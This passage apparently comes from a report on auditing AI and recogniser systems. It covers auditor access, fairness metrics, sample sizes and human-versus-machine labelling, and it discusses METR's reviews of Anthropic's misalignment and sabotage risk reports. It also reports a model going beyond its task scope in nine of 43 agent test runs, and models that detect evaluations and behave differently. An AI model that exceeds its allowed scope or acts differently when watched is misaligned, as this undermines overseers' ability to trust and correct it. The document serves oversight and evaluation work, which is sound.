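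Interviews work best when the auditor chooses whom to speak to. In one study of PwC's factory monitoring, the accounting firm's auditors missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and the interviewees beforehand.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the ability to send inputs and read outputs, partly because that access makes it hard to isolate a system's components. An auditor limited to it also has to guess which inputs will cause failures, because there are too many to try. With the model's weights, the auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would alter the output most, and use this to search for failures directly. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to find out whether a dangerous ability is missing or merely suppressed. Documents and code help the auditor choose tests and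 trace failures to their causes. Casper and colleagues want every audit to disclose what access the auditor had, since finding no problems is weaker evidence when the search was shallower.

Cen and Alur defend black-box access as a minimum. They argue mainly that outputs are evidence about the specific model under audit, whereas training records are evidence about many models the developer could have built. Black-box tests also reveal fewer of the developer's secrets, and an auditor can reuse them after the architecture changes. Cen and Alur go too far when they say the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, because that is true only if the firm gives the auditor the version its customers use. They do accept that such tests cannot show what the developers intended or whether the developers followed good practice.

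The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. An auditor checking the claim that the shops produce at most 10 wrong alerts per 100,000 visits mainly needs the alert pictures, and the weights add very little. Black-box testing is weak for checking a claim that no simple disguise can make the matcher confuse two people, because the auditor might never try a disguise that works, such as a particular pair of glasses. Much of Casper and colleagues' case concerns general-purpose models, whose makers want to claim that something dangerous will never happen, and claims of that sort need the deepest access.

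### Testing without permission

Some auditors work without asking the company for access, as ProPublica did in its analysis of COMPAS and the Algorithmic Justice League did in Gender Shades, its audit of commercial face-analysis products. Raji and colleagues point out that NIST had tested face recognition regularly for years but measured differences between demographic groups only after Gender Shades.

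An advantage of uninvited testing is that the firm cannot choose the questions, prepare for the day or hold back the report. In a study of 205 English hospitals, patients rated the hospitals cleaner during periods when inspections took place. Unannounced visits to nursing homes gave better information about care, though announced visits could be better for finding organisational problems, presumably because the relevant staff were present.

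Testers bear the legal risk. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch, and the face-recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil-society critics. Terms of service often forbid automated data collection, and breaking them has at times looked like a crime under a US anti-hacking law. A federal court ruled in 2020 that research into algorithmic discrimination did not violate that law. A journalist later told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that courts remained divided and that the threat "constantly hangs as a specter" over the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes legal protection for good-faith testers who follow accepted practice.

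This method works well for products that anyone can query thousands of times, such as a public chatbot, but poorly for the supermarkets. If the shops produce 9 wrong alerts per 100,000 visits, volunteers would need about 11,000 visits, on average, to trigger one. They might not know about the alert, because a guard who compared the two faces and dismissed it would never approach them.

### Reasons to refuse, and ways round them

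The usual objection to giving auditors access is that it would expose trade secrets, and this objection has some force. Cen and Alur think the training procedure is probably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial AI product. A California privacy law requires risk assessments but lets companies leave trade secrets out of them. Suppliers also raise the objection with their own customers who want to test the components they bought.

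Several older industries let outsiders read secrets under supervision. In a company takeover, a "clean team" examines confidential files and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends similar arrangements, with auditors working on the company's premises or on monitored laptops. It also recommends keeping the company from watching the tests, since a developer who sees the questions can train for them. Secure enclaves can help with both problems. These are sealed areas of a processor where a program can run while its contents stay hidden from the machine's owner. The software group OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Neither side had to reveal its material to the other, but the trial covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

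Access to personal data is harder to arrange, because every alert in the shops contains a face. An auditor could ask the chain's computer for totals and receive each answer with a little random error added, which prevents anyone from working out a single visitor's record. That would be accurate enough for the number of alerts in forty shops, but if a small ethnic group had three wrong alerts, an error of two either way would ruin the comparison with other groups. The method also cannot establish which alerts were wrong, because somebody has to look at the pictures. Reviewers who work on site and take away only their counts would be better here, although the firm then controls the room and the files in it.

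A contract can bar an auditor from disclosing findings even when it grants full access. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Several cited client confidentiality. Yet 82% of respondents thought the law should require some disclosure of results. Disclosure terms are best settled before the auditor signs, while the companies involved still need something from the auditor.

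Auditors in the survey ranked unwilling firms and cost as their two biggest barriers. Expertise is also scarce, and a large team with full access can still run poor tests. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, made this point, saying that evaluators need the right skills and tests need to be repeatable, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a lead auditor could subcontract specialist work. For the shops, that might mean a statistician, someone who understands face matching and someone who can get guards to talk.

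When a firm refuses access without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* says the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can. Cen and Alur link the effect of withholding evidence to the burden of proof. Withholding helps a firm if the audit starts from the presumption that its system complies, but hurts it if the firm has to show compliance.

### Four levels of assurance

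Readers of an audit's verdict need to know how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The paper says its cost figures are rough guesses.

| Level | Time and access | What could still escape the auditor | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
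| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, sample logs, incident records, interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

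At AAL-1 the auditor mostly relies on what the company says. At AAL-2 the auditor reproduces some of the company's tests and checks that staff follow the written procedures. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it described AAL-1 audits as already feasible, AAL-2 audits as possibly feasible by the middle of the year, and AAL-4 audits as infeasible.

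The levels are a proposal, and a company could presumably claim a higher level than it deserved. They also measure how well an audit is protected against being misled, not how statistically precise it is. An AAL-3 audit of the supermarkets that reviewed only a week of alerts could have a wider margin of error than a lower-level audit that reviewed six months of them. Still, a stated level would stop readers from mistaking a three-week test for an investigation of the whole company.

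### METR at Anthropic

METR's relationship with Anthropic is the best current test of deeper access, because few other companies have let outsiders publish so much about what they saw. It is broader than a product audit because it concerns Anthropic's assessment of catastrophic risk, including risk from models the company uses internally. It also lacks the measurable limit that an audit criterion needs.

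Anthropic first shared documents with METR, giving it redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and an unredacted report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's next assessment, its *Risk Report* (2026), covered models up to July 2026. It argued that misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. It based this on claims about what the models could do, how well training had aligned them, and how well monitoring and other safeguards would contain them.

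Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement is much weaker support than a headline saying that METR agreed would suggest, because more capable models would remove the main reason for it.

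Anthropic withheld some examples from the published report, and these led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider who had only the published report would have trusted the monitoring too much.

For the review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. A reviewer who works from one document can judge the evidence in it but is unlikely to find what its writers left out. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR reports that the company's feedback did not change the review's conclusions.

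Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

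METR used this deeper access for two publications on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers could check little of the reasoning behind them.

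Gyges (2026) had argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that it was not. METR disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges added that METR had too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. The loss of the veto answers part of this criticism. The comparison with banks is still generous, though, because a bank cannot end its supervisor's visit, whereas METR is there by agreement.

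Apollo Research, another evaluator, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI towards this kind of arrangement. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes Apollo's approach. Evaluators inside the AI company test specific claims, such as the claim that monitors cover every internal use of its models, which a single unmonitored use would refute.

The supermarkets could easily adopt one of METR's terms, the auditor's right to say that the company has removed something from the report and whether the findings depended on it. They would not need to host six auditors in their offices to do this. The same disclosure would have helped readers of the HireVue audit.

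## Choosing a measure and estimating it on a live service

An auditor with good access still has to decide what to count. An alert system can flag the wrong visitor or miss one it should have flagged. The auditor can divide the number of either kind of error by several different totals, and the choice of total can change the audit's conclusion.

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, reached opposite conclusions about the tool using data on the same defendants. COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from Broward County, Florida, obtained through a public records request, with defendants' criminal records from the next two years. It treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

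| | 3,696 Black defendants | 2,454 white defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of reoffenders with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value: share of higher-risk scores that proved right | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score, and white reoffenders were more likely than Black ones to have a low score. Northpointe relied on predictive parity, which means that the predictive value was similar for both groups.

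As Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), these findings are two sides of the same arithmetic. Any tool that sorts people into higher and lower risk obeys this identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate and PPV is the positive predictive value. TPR is the true positive rate, the share of reoffenders who get a higher-risk score.

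Suppose a tool has a PPV and a TPR of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend, and the tool flags 300 of them. Since only 60% of its flags are right, it must also flag 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, so its false positive rate is 40%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool flags 180 of them, along with 120 of the 700 who do not, so its false positive rate is about 17%. People who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though a flag is equally reliable in both.

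If base rates differ between groups and the tool makes mistakes, a tool with equal predictive values across groups cannot also have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Chouldechova cites a similar result by Kleinberg and colleagues for calibration. Critics said ProPublica's cut-off for high risk was too low, but the imbalance in error rates persisted at higher cut-offs. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

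The identity can also be used to estimate how much of the gap comes from the base rates. If white defendants had reoffended at the Black defendants' rate, with the same predictive value and true positive rate, their false positive rate would have been about 38% instead of 23%, closing roughly two thirds of the gap. This estimate is crude because a different base rate would probably have changed the other two figures as well.

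The base rate was uncertain. ProPublica counted new arrests, which depend on policing as well as on crime. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had also misapplied a date cut-off. Correcting this lowered the dataset's two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The mistake affected the predictive values, which Northpointe preferred as a measure, but made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, which ProPublica preferred.

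Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The choice of measure should depend partly on who bears the error. A judge who reads a high score wants to know how often such scores are right. A defendant who is not going to reoffend cares more about the chance of getting a high score. ProPublica made a similar point in its reply to Northpointe. For the supermarkets, the guard is in the judge's position and the innocent shopper is in the defendant's. Their criterion protects the shopper by limiting wrong alerts per visit. If it had required only that alerts be equally reliable for every group, innocent members of a group with more people on the watchlist could have faced many more wrong alerts.

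### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio, the main statistic in New York's hiring audits, compares groups' selection rates regardless of whether the tool selected the right people. *The Rules of the City of New York* give an example in which 100 Hispanic women apply for a job and 40 get an interview. If the most selected group has a rate of 50%, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. When a tool produces scores instead of selecting people, the ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the sample's median.

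The usual limit comes from the 1978 US hiring guidelines. Under their four-fifths rule (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a disadvantage that the employer must justify. In the example, the women's ratio is exactly 0.8 with 40 interviews and would fall below it with 39. Under the guidelines, such a small change should not decide the matter. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small.

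The ratio is easy to calculate because it doesn't require ground truth, but for the same reason a tool that picked candidates by lottery would tend to pass. The result can also depend on which outcome the auditor counts. If a tool accepts 96% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.94, which looks fine. But the tool rejects 4% of the first group and 10% of the second, a rate two and a half times as high. In an alert system, being selected is the harm, so an auditor should look for groups with unusually high selection rates. The supermarkets' criterion does this by comparing each group's rate of wrong alerts with the overall rate.

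The four-fifths rule's legal standing in the US is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact, or unequal outcomes regardless of intent, were unconstitutional. The opinion does not change the underlying statute or end private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC has also proposed to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule. National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action on part of them in November, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Auditors can still use the ratio, but they may need other grounds for using 0.8 as a limit.

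### Why most alerts can be wrong

Base rates matter even more when what a system looks for is rare. A chain busier than the forty supermarkets might have 100,000 visitors a day, 20 of whom are on its watchlist. Its matcher detects 90% of those 20. Its false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people not on the watchlist that still return a match, is 0.1%.

The 99,980 other visitors set off about 100 false alerts, and the 20 people on the watchlist set off 18 true ones. Only about 15% of the alerts are correct, although the supplier could truthfully advertise that its matcher is right about 99.9% of visitors who are not on the watchlist. The next table keeps the detection rate at 90% and varies the other assumptions.

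| Visitors on the watchlist, out of 100,000 | FPIR | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | about 2 | 100 | 2% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 180 | 100 | 64% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 18 | 10 | 64% |

The third row has the same matcher as the first two, but a far larger share of its alerts are right, only because more banned people came back. The fourth row has a matcher with a tenth of the false alerts, and its share is the same 64%. The share of alerts that are right is therefore a poor way to compare matchers across shops. Staff confirmed 69% of alerts in the Foodstuffs trial, but that figure is little help in judging the matcher unless we also know how many banned people visited.

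When 15% of alerts are right, a guard dismisses five or six alerts for every correct one. An auditor should report both the share of alerts that are right and the number of wrong alerts per visit. Both are fairly easy to get, since the auditor needs only a count of visitors and a careful check of the alerts. The detection rate is much harder to measure, because the auditor would have to find the two banned people the system missed among the 99,882 visitors who set off no alert.

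### Missing, late and borrowed labels

Few organisations check the cases their system did not flag, though these can contain more errors than the flagged ones. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examined labels that the language model Qwen assigned to LinkedIn records. Human readers reviewed 350 records without seeing Qwen's labels and found 62 misses and only eight false positives. An auditor who checked only the records Qwen flagged would have overlooked all 62 misses.

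The study estimated that misses caused 91% of the bias in its results, with a 90% interval from 58% to 99%, and so recommended that further checks concentrate on unflagged records. When it added a rule based on location to Qwen's labels, the same sample contained 28 misses and 12 false positives. Misses then accounted for about half the bias, and the study instead recommended checking both flagged and unflagged records. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the pattern of errors stays the same after a system is adjusted.

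Other labels exist but arrive late. ProPublica had to wait two years to learn who had reoffended, and a supplier might replace its software several times in that time. Research quoted in Rao and colleagues' NIST report describes correct labels for deployed systems as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

Human decisions can also bias the labels, because people usually make them after seeing the system's output. A guard who reads "match" on a phone is more likely to see a resemblance. If guards agreed with every alert, the system would have no recorded errors. Similarly, a judge may detain a defendant because of a high score, and then nobody can find out whether that person would have reoffended if released. ProPublica partly addressed this problem by excluding time in custody from one of its analyses.

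Surveying users does not solve the problem either. One participant in NIST's workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. A bank relying on such a survey would learn about its chatbot's rude or obviously useless answers, but customers who believed a wrong answer about a fee would have no reason to complain.

### Ways to establish the right answer

An auditor can choose among several ways to obtain ground truth, and each leaves some bias behind.

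| Method | What the auditor does | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks of unflagged cases | Draws cases at random from those the system passed over and works out the right answer | Reviewers' own mistakes, which can outnumber rare misses |
| Planted test cases | Sends through cases whose right answer is already known | Plants may be easier than real cases, and staff may recognise them |
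| Paired testing | Submits two cases that differ in one respect | Pairs may differ in other ways too, and may be unlike real cases |
| Expert relabelling | Has specialists judge cases afresh, without the system's output | Mistakes that the experts share |
| Combined human and machine labels | Uses a small human-labelled sample to correct a large machine-labelled one | Human errors, and a sample from the wrong period or population |

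Random checks are the most direct method and work well when misses are common, as they were in the LinkedIn records. They are almost useless for the busy chain. Only about one in 50,000 of its unflagged visitors is on the watchlist, so a reviewer would have to check an average of about 50,000 faces to find one miss. A reviewer who wrongly declared a match once in every 1,000 faces would report about 50 false matches for every real one.

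The auditor would have a better chance of finding misses by checking everyone who scored just below the threshold and a small random sample of the rest, then weighting the results to allow for the uneven sampling. Without the random sample, the audit would miss banned visitors whose faces the camera never properly captured. With or without it, the shops would have to keep pictures of innocent people for longer. It would be odd to weaken the protection that quick deletion gives thousands of shoppers in order to find a handful of misses.

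Planted cases suit the shops better. The supermarkets' criterion requires alerts for at least 80 of 100 volunteers on the watchlist. If the system detects 90, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 82% to 95%, so it passes. If it detects 85, the interval runs from about 76% to 91% and the result is inconclusive. These intervals account for chance but not for differences between volunteers and shoplifters. Volunteers tend to supply a decent photograph and walk past the camera with their heads up, so the auditor should ask some of them to wear caps and enrol some from old CCTV stills. The auditor should also not tell the guards the schedule.

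Paired testing has long been used to investigate housing and job discrimination, and is most useful when nobody can say what the right answer is. An auditor of a hiring tool might submit the same CV under two names. A consistent difference in the scores would need explaining even if the auditor didn't know whether the candidate deserved an interview. But a name can suggest class or age as well as ethnicity, and the difference may be larger or smaller for real applicants than for invented CVs. In the supermarkets, the same volunteer could walk through the same door at noon and again at four, which would separate the effect of the low sun from differences between faces.

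Experts can relabel alerts fairly quickly, but a guarantee about a large dataset may take more of their time than anyone will pay for. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) studied this problem with wildlife observations that help determine payments under biodiversity credit programmes, and found that one classical statistical guarantee could require a prohibitive number of checks. Its method has experts first check the labels that most affect the final score. It treats the experts' labels as correct, while acknowledging that experts make mistakes. ProPublica found mistakes in its own ground truth when it checked 400 randomly chosen cases and estimated that 3.75% linked a defendant to the wrong criminal record.

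The wildlife study uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the auditor checks the results and whenever the auditor decides to stop. Ordinary confidence intervals lack this property, which could easily cause problems for the supermarkets because their decision rule requires an inconclusive test to run for longer. An auditor who recalculated an ordinary interval every evening and stopped as soon as the system passed would approve too many bad systems. The chain should either fix the length of any extension in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks.

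### A few human labels and many machine labels

A bank that wants to know how often its chatbot gives wrong answers can pay people to check a few hundred answers, or have another AI model grade 20,000 overnight. The AI grader will also make mistakes. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that treating machine labels, such as these grades, as direct observations is invalid and increases the rate of false findings.

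Prediction-powered inference, the method in that paper's title, uses the human labels to measure the grader's bias and subtract it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a formula for it, which in words is:

estimate = λ × (average machine label on the unchecked cases) + average of (human label − λ × machine label) on the checked cases

The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the machine grader. At λ = 0 the estimate is the ordinary average of the human labels, and at λ = 1 it makes full use of the grader.

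Suppose the grader marks 6% of the 20,000 answers as wrong. People check another 400 answers, chosen at random, and find that 36 are wrong, or 9%. The grader marks 28 of the same 400 as wrong, or 7%, which is two percentage points too low. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is therefore 6% + 2% = 8%.

The gain in precision depends on how closely the grader agrees with the people. If they disagree about 16 of the 400 answers, the 95% margin of error is about 2.0 points either way. The 400 human labels alone would give a margin of 2.8 points, and the bank would need about 800 to reach 2.0 points. If they disagree about 40 of the answers, the margin grows to 3.1 points, which is worse than using the human labels alone. A well-chosen λ prevents this loss by giving a poor grader less weight.

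Choosing λ well takes data, however. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that the method is most attractive when human labels are scarce, but the auditor has to use those same few labels to judge how accurate the machine is. If λ is fixed beforehand, the estimate is unbiased even when the machine is inaccurate, but its precision may not improve. A bank with 30 human labels should probably collect more before trying to refine its estimation method.

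Auditors can also choose which cases people check. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends more cases to people where the machine predictions are uncertain, and picks among several machine predictors according to their cost. In tests that included clinical monitoring and bank marketing data, it could produce narrower confidence intervals than methods with a single predictor, though the gains varied. The auditor has to know each case's chance of selection to weight the results properly, so someone at the bank who just picks out interesting conversations for review will make the estimate unreliable.

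Some methods try to do without human labels. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) cites work by Egami and Shin that estimates the error rates of three or more machine readers from their labels alone. The method assumes that the readers make mistakes independently, given the true answer and the features of the case. This assumption is doubtful for language models, which learn from much of the same text and may all misread the same sarcastic customer. A small human check would give the auditor a chance to notice these shared mistakes.

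### How many cases an audit needs

A test with no errors can make a system look more reliable than it is. If a system's true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the error rate. After 300 trials without an error, the rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that a system produces fewer than 10 wrong alerts per 100,000 visits, an auditor would need about 30,000 visits with no wrong alerts.

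Comparing two groups takes many more cases. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, the approximate number in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Error rates to tell apart | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 80 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
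| 0.01% and 0.02% | 235,000 |

One rate is double the other in every row, but the auditor needs more cases when the error is rarer. The formula counts only cases in which the error could have happened. The auditor would need 1,140 visits by people on the watchlist from each group to discover that a matcher missed 4% of one group's banned visitors and 2% of another's. The busy chain gets 20 such visits a day from all groups together.

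These numbers show a fault in the supermarkets' criterion. Under that criterion, no group's rate of wrong alerts may exceed 1.5 times the overall rate, and the chain fails if any measured result breaks its limit. Suppose one ethnic group makes up 2% of the million visits in a four-week test, and the true rate is 10 wrong alerts per 100,000 visits for every group. The group's 20,000 visits should produce two wrong alerts, and the limit is three. Chance alone would produce four or more about one time in seven, so the chain could easily fail for discrimination even if its system treated everyone alike.

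A better rule would fail the chain only if the whole confidence interval lay above the limit, and call the result inconclusive if the interval included the limit. That is fairer to the chain but does little to protect the group. If the group's true rate were 1.5 times the overall rate, the auditor would need about 360,000 visits by its members for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20,000 visits per test, that would take 18 tests, or well over a year.

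Audits often exclude small groups. New York's rules let a bias audit leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, according to National Law Review. For an employer with 1,000 applicants, that means fewer than 20 people, so one extra interview changes the group's selection rate by at least five percentage points. A ratio based on so few people would be very noisy, but if they are left out, nobody checks how the tool treats them. The EEOC's guidelines suggest looking at a longer period, or at similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. Several retailers with the same matcher could therefore pool their results if their cameras and thresholds were similar enough. The auditor could also recruit more volunteers from the small group, since the number of planted cases does not depend on how often the group's members shop.

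All these calculations assume that cases are independent, but in shops they are not. A regular customer who looks like a banned person might set off an alert every Saturday. Ten wrong alerts could then involve ten people or just two. If they involve two, that is worse for those two and gives the auditor less information about everyone else. The report should give the number of people affected as well as the number of alerts, if the auditor can work it out without building another face database.

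### Chatbots and agents

Generative products add the problem that the same input can produce different outputs. Rao and colleagues cite a warning in earlier NIST work on AI agents that an agent given the same task twice may produce different results. One correct answer from the bank's chatbot therefore doesn't show that the next customer with the same question will get it.

Two chatbots could each give wrong answers 5% of the time and need different repairs. One might always fail on the same 5% of questions, perhaps those about joint accounts, while the other failed occasionally on everything. An auditor can tell them apart only by asking each question several times. But ten runs of 100 questions provide less information than 1,000 separate questions. For the first chatbot, the extra runs would only confirm that it gets the joint-account questions wrong. An auditor should report how many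 questions they used and how many times they asked each one, and calculate the margin of error from the variation between questions.

Tests of agents are expensive to repeat. Participants in NIST's workshops singled out the cost of monitoring "lengthy agentic tasks". If a task takes hours and the auditor can run it only 20 times, 20 runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 14%. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond its scope in nine of 43 runs. Even if the runs were independent, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 35% under those test conditions. The test also shows why an auditor should read the log of an agent's actions. An agent can do damage while completing its task, and a grader who saw only the final result would pass it.

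Many outputs have no single right answer. Two explanations of an overdraft can be equally good but worded differently, so comparing each one with a reference answer would mark some good explanations as wrong. Auditors can instead split the judgement into conditions that a reviewer can check, such as whether the answer gives the correct fee, invents a policy or tells the customer how to complain. At least two people should grade a sample independently. If one passes 92% of the answers and the other 84%, the audit should report both figures, because whether the service meets a 90% threshold would depend on who graded it.

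AI models are the obvious way to grade thousands of such answers. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists the evaluation of language models among the main uses of its method, which would use a few human ratings of factuality, helpfulness or toxicity to correct a large number of machine ratings. The errors in the Qwen labels are a good reason to keep the human ratings. A grader that missed wrong answers as often as Qwen missed relevant records would make the bank's chatbot look much better than it was, and using it to grade 20,000 answers would make the estimate look precise without correcting the error.

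A small human check can reveal that a grader is biased without reliably showing which errors cause the bias. In a simulation in *Who Is the Regression About?*, misses caused 12% of the bias. A check of 400 records estimated their share at 45%, with an interval from 12% to 80%. With 1,500 records, the estimate fell to 21%, but the interval still ran from 2% to 52%. The bank's 400 human labels would be enough to estimate the overall error rate reasonably well, but redesigning the grader based on them would be rash.

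Vadlamani and colleagues ask who audits the auditor when one AI model checks another. The bank can partly address this by testing the grader like any other recogniser. An auditor could pad some answers with useless text to see whether the grader gives longer answers higher marks, and compare its marks with human marks for each type of question. The bank could also choose a grader from a different developer, in case models overrate answers that resemble their own. It should keep the same version of the grader throughout the test, since switching to a stricter one would make the chatbot appear to get worse.

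Planted cases are less reliable for these products than for face matchers. Rao and colleagues cite findings that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, so a model may behave differently in use. Sampling real conversations avoids this problem, but the auditor would then read what customers told their bank in confidence. Workshop participants were still asking how to review system logs while preserving privacy.

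## Verifying a product built on another company's recogniser

Counting a product's errors does not show whether the integrator's part of the product or the bought recogniser caused them. This is awkward for the integrator, which puts its name on the product and has to explain the mistakes to customers. It knows what it sent to the recogniser and what came back, perhaps with a score, but usually very little about how the recogniser produced that result.

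A hypothetical firm sells colleges a tool that marks spoken exam answers. It wrote the software that marks the text but rents speech-to-text from a much larger supplier. If students with a particular accent get lower marks than they deserve, the college will complain to the firm. Unlike the college, the firm can at least send recordings straight to the recogniser and read the transcripts before its own software marks them.

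*Out of Context* (Lewicki, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sorts rented AI by how much control the buyer has. On an "AutoML" platform, the buyer supplies the data and the service trains a model on it. An AI API, like the exam firm's speech-to-text, gives the buyer a finished model to send requests to. A fully managed service, such as a hiring or radiology platform, handles a whole workflow. Buyers, researchers and regulators can often test an API directly. Managed services tend to be open only to customers or to offer limited demonstrations, and they may combine several models that outsiders can't test separately.

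### Training data the buyer cannot see

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) gives the best account of this obstacle inside a company, the drug maker AstraZeneca. Mökander and Floridi spent 12 months watching the company prepare for and undergo an AI audit, sitting in on meetings and interviewing 18 people. AstraZeneca's own rules called for robust, inclusive training data, so the external auditors asked how teams had collected and cleaned their data.

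The question worked only for systems that AstraZeneca had trained itself. For bought systems, neither the company nor its auditors could fully see the supplier's data or processes. One participant said of a partner's system, "I don't know to be honest. We don't have access to that data." The participant had asked the partner for the data but didn't get it. AstraZeneca had a turnover of $26 billion, so a small exam firm is unlikely to get more from a supplier.

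The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours. It examined how AstraZeneca managed its AI projects but included no technical tests of any model, so it could not establish whether a bought system worked equally well for different patients. Running test cases through the bought systems would have helped establish this without requiring the suppliers' data. Mökander and Floridi also warn that if a company's rules apply only to its in-house systems, teams have a reason to outsource their riskier projects. The study covers only AstraZeneca, which funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, as the paper discloses.

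A buyer without access to the training data cannot check whether it included the buyer's own test recordings. If it did, the test results would overstate how well the recogniser performs.

### Test results from somewhere else

A supplier can report an accurate average that is of little use to a particular buyer. Lewicki and colleagues sent photographs from a public dataset to age-estimation services from Amazon, Baidu, Face++ and Microsoft. When they split the results only by race, Amazon's average error was fairly even, at 7 to 9 years. But its error was 16 to 20 years for people aged 60 and over, compared with 5 or 6 for younger people. Face++ was out by 7 to 9 years for the older group, but by 11 to 14 years for Black, Indian and white children under 15, for whom Amazon's error was only 3 to 5 years. A care home and a school would therefore have reason to choose different services, although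 Lewicki and colleagues do not trust age estimation at all.

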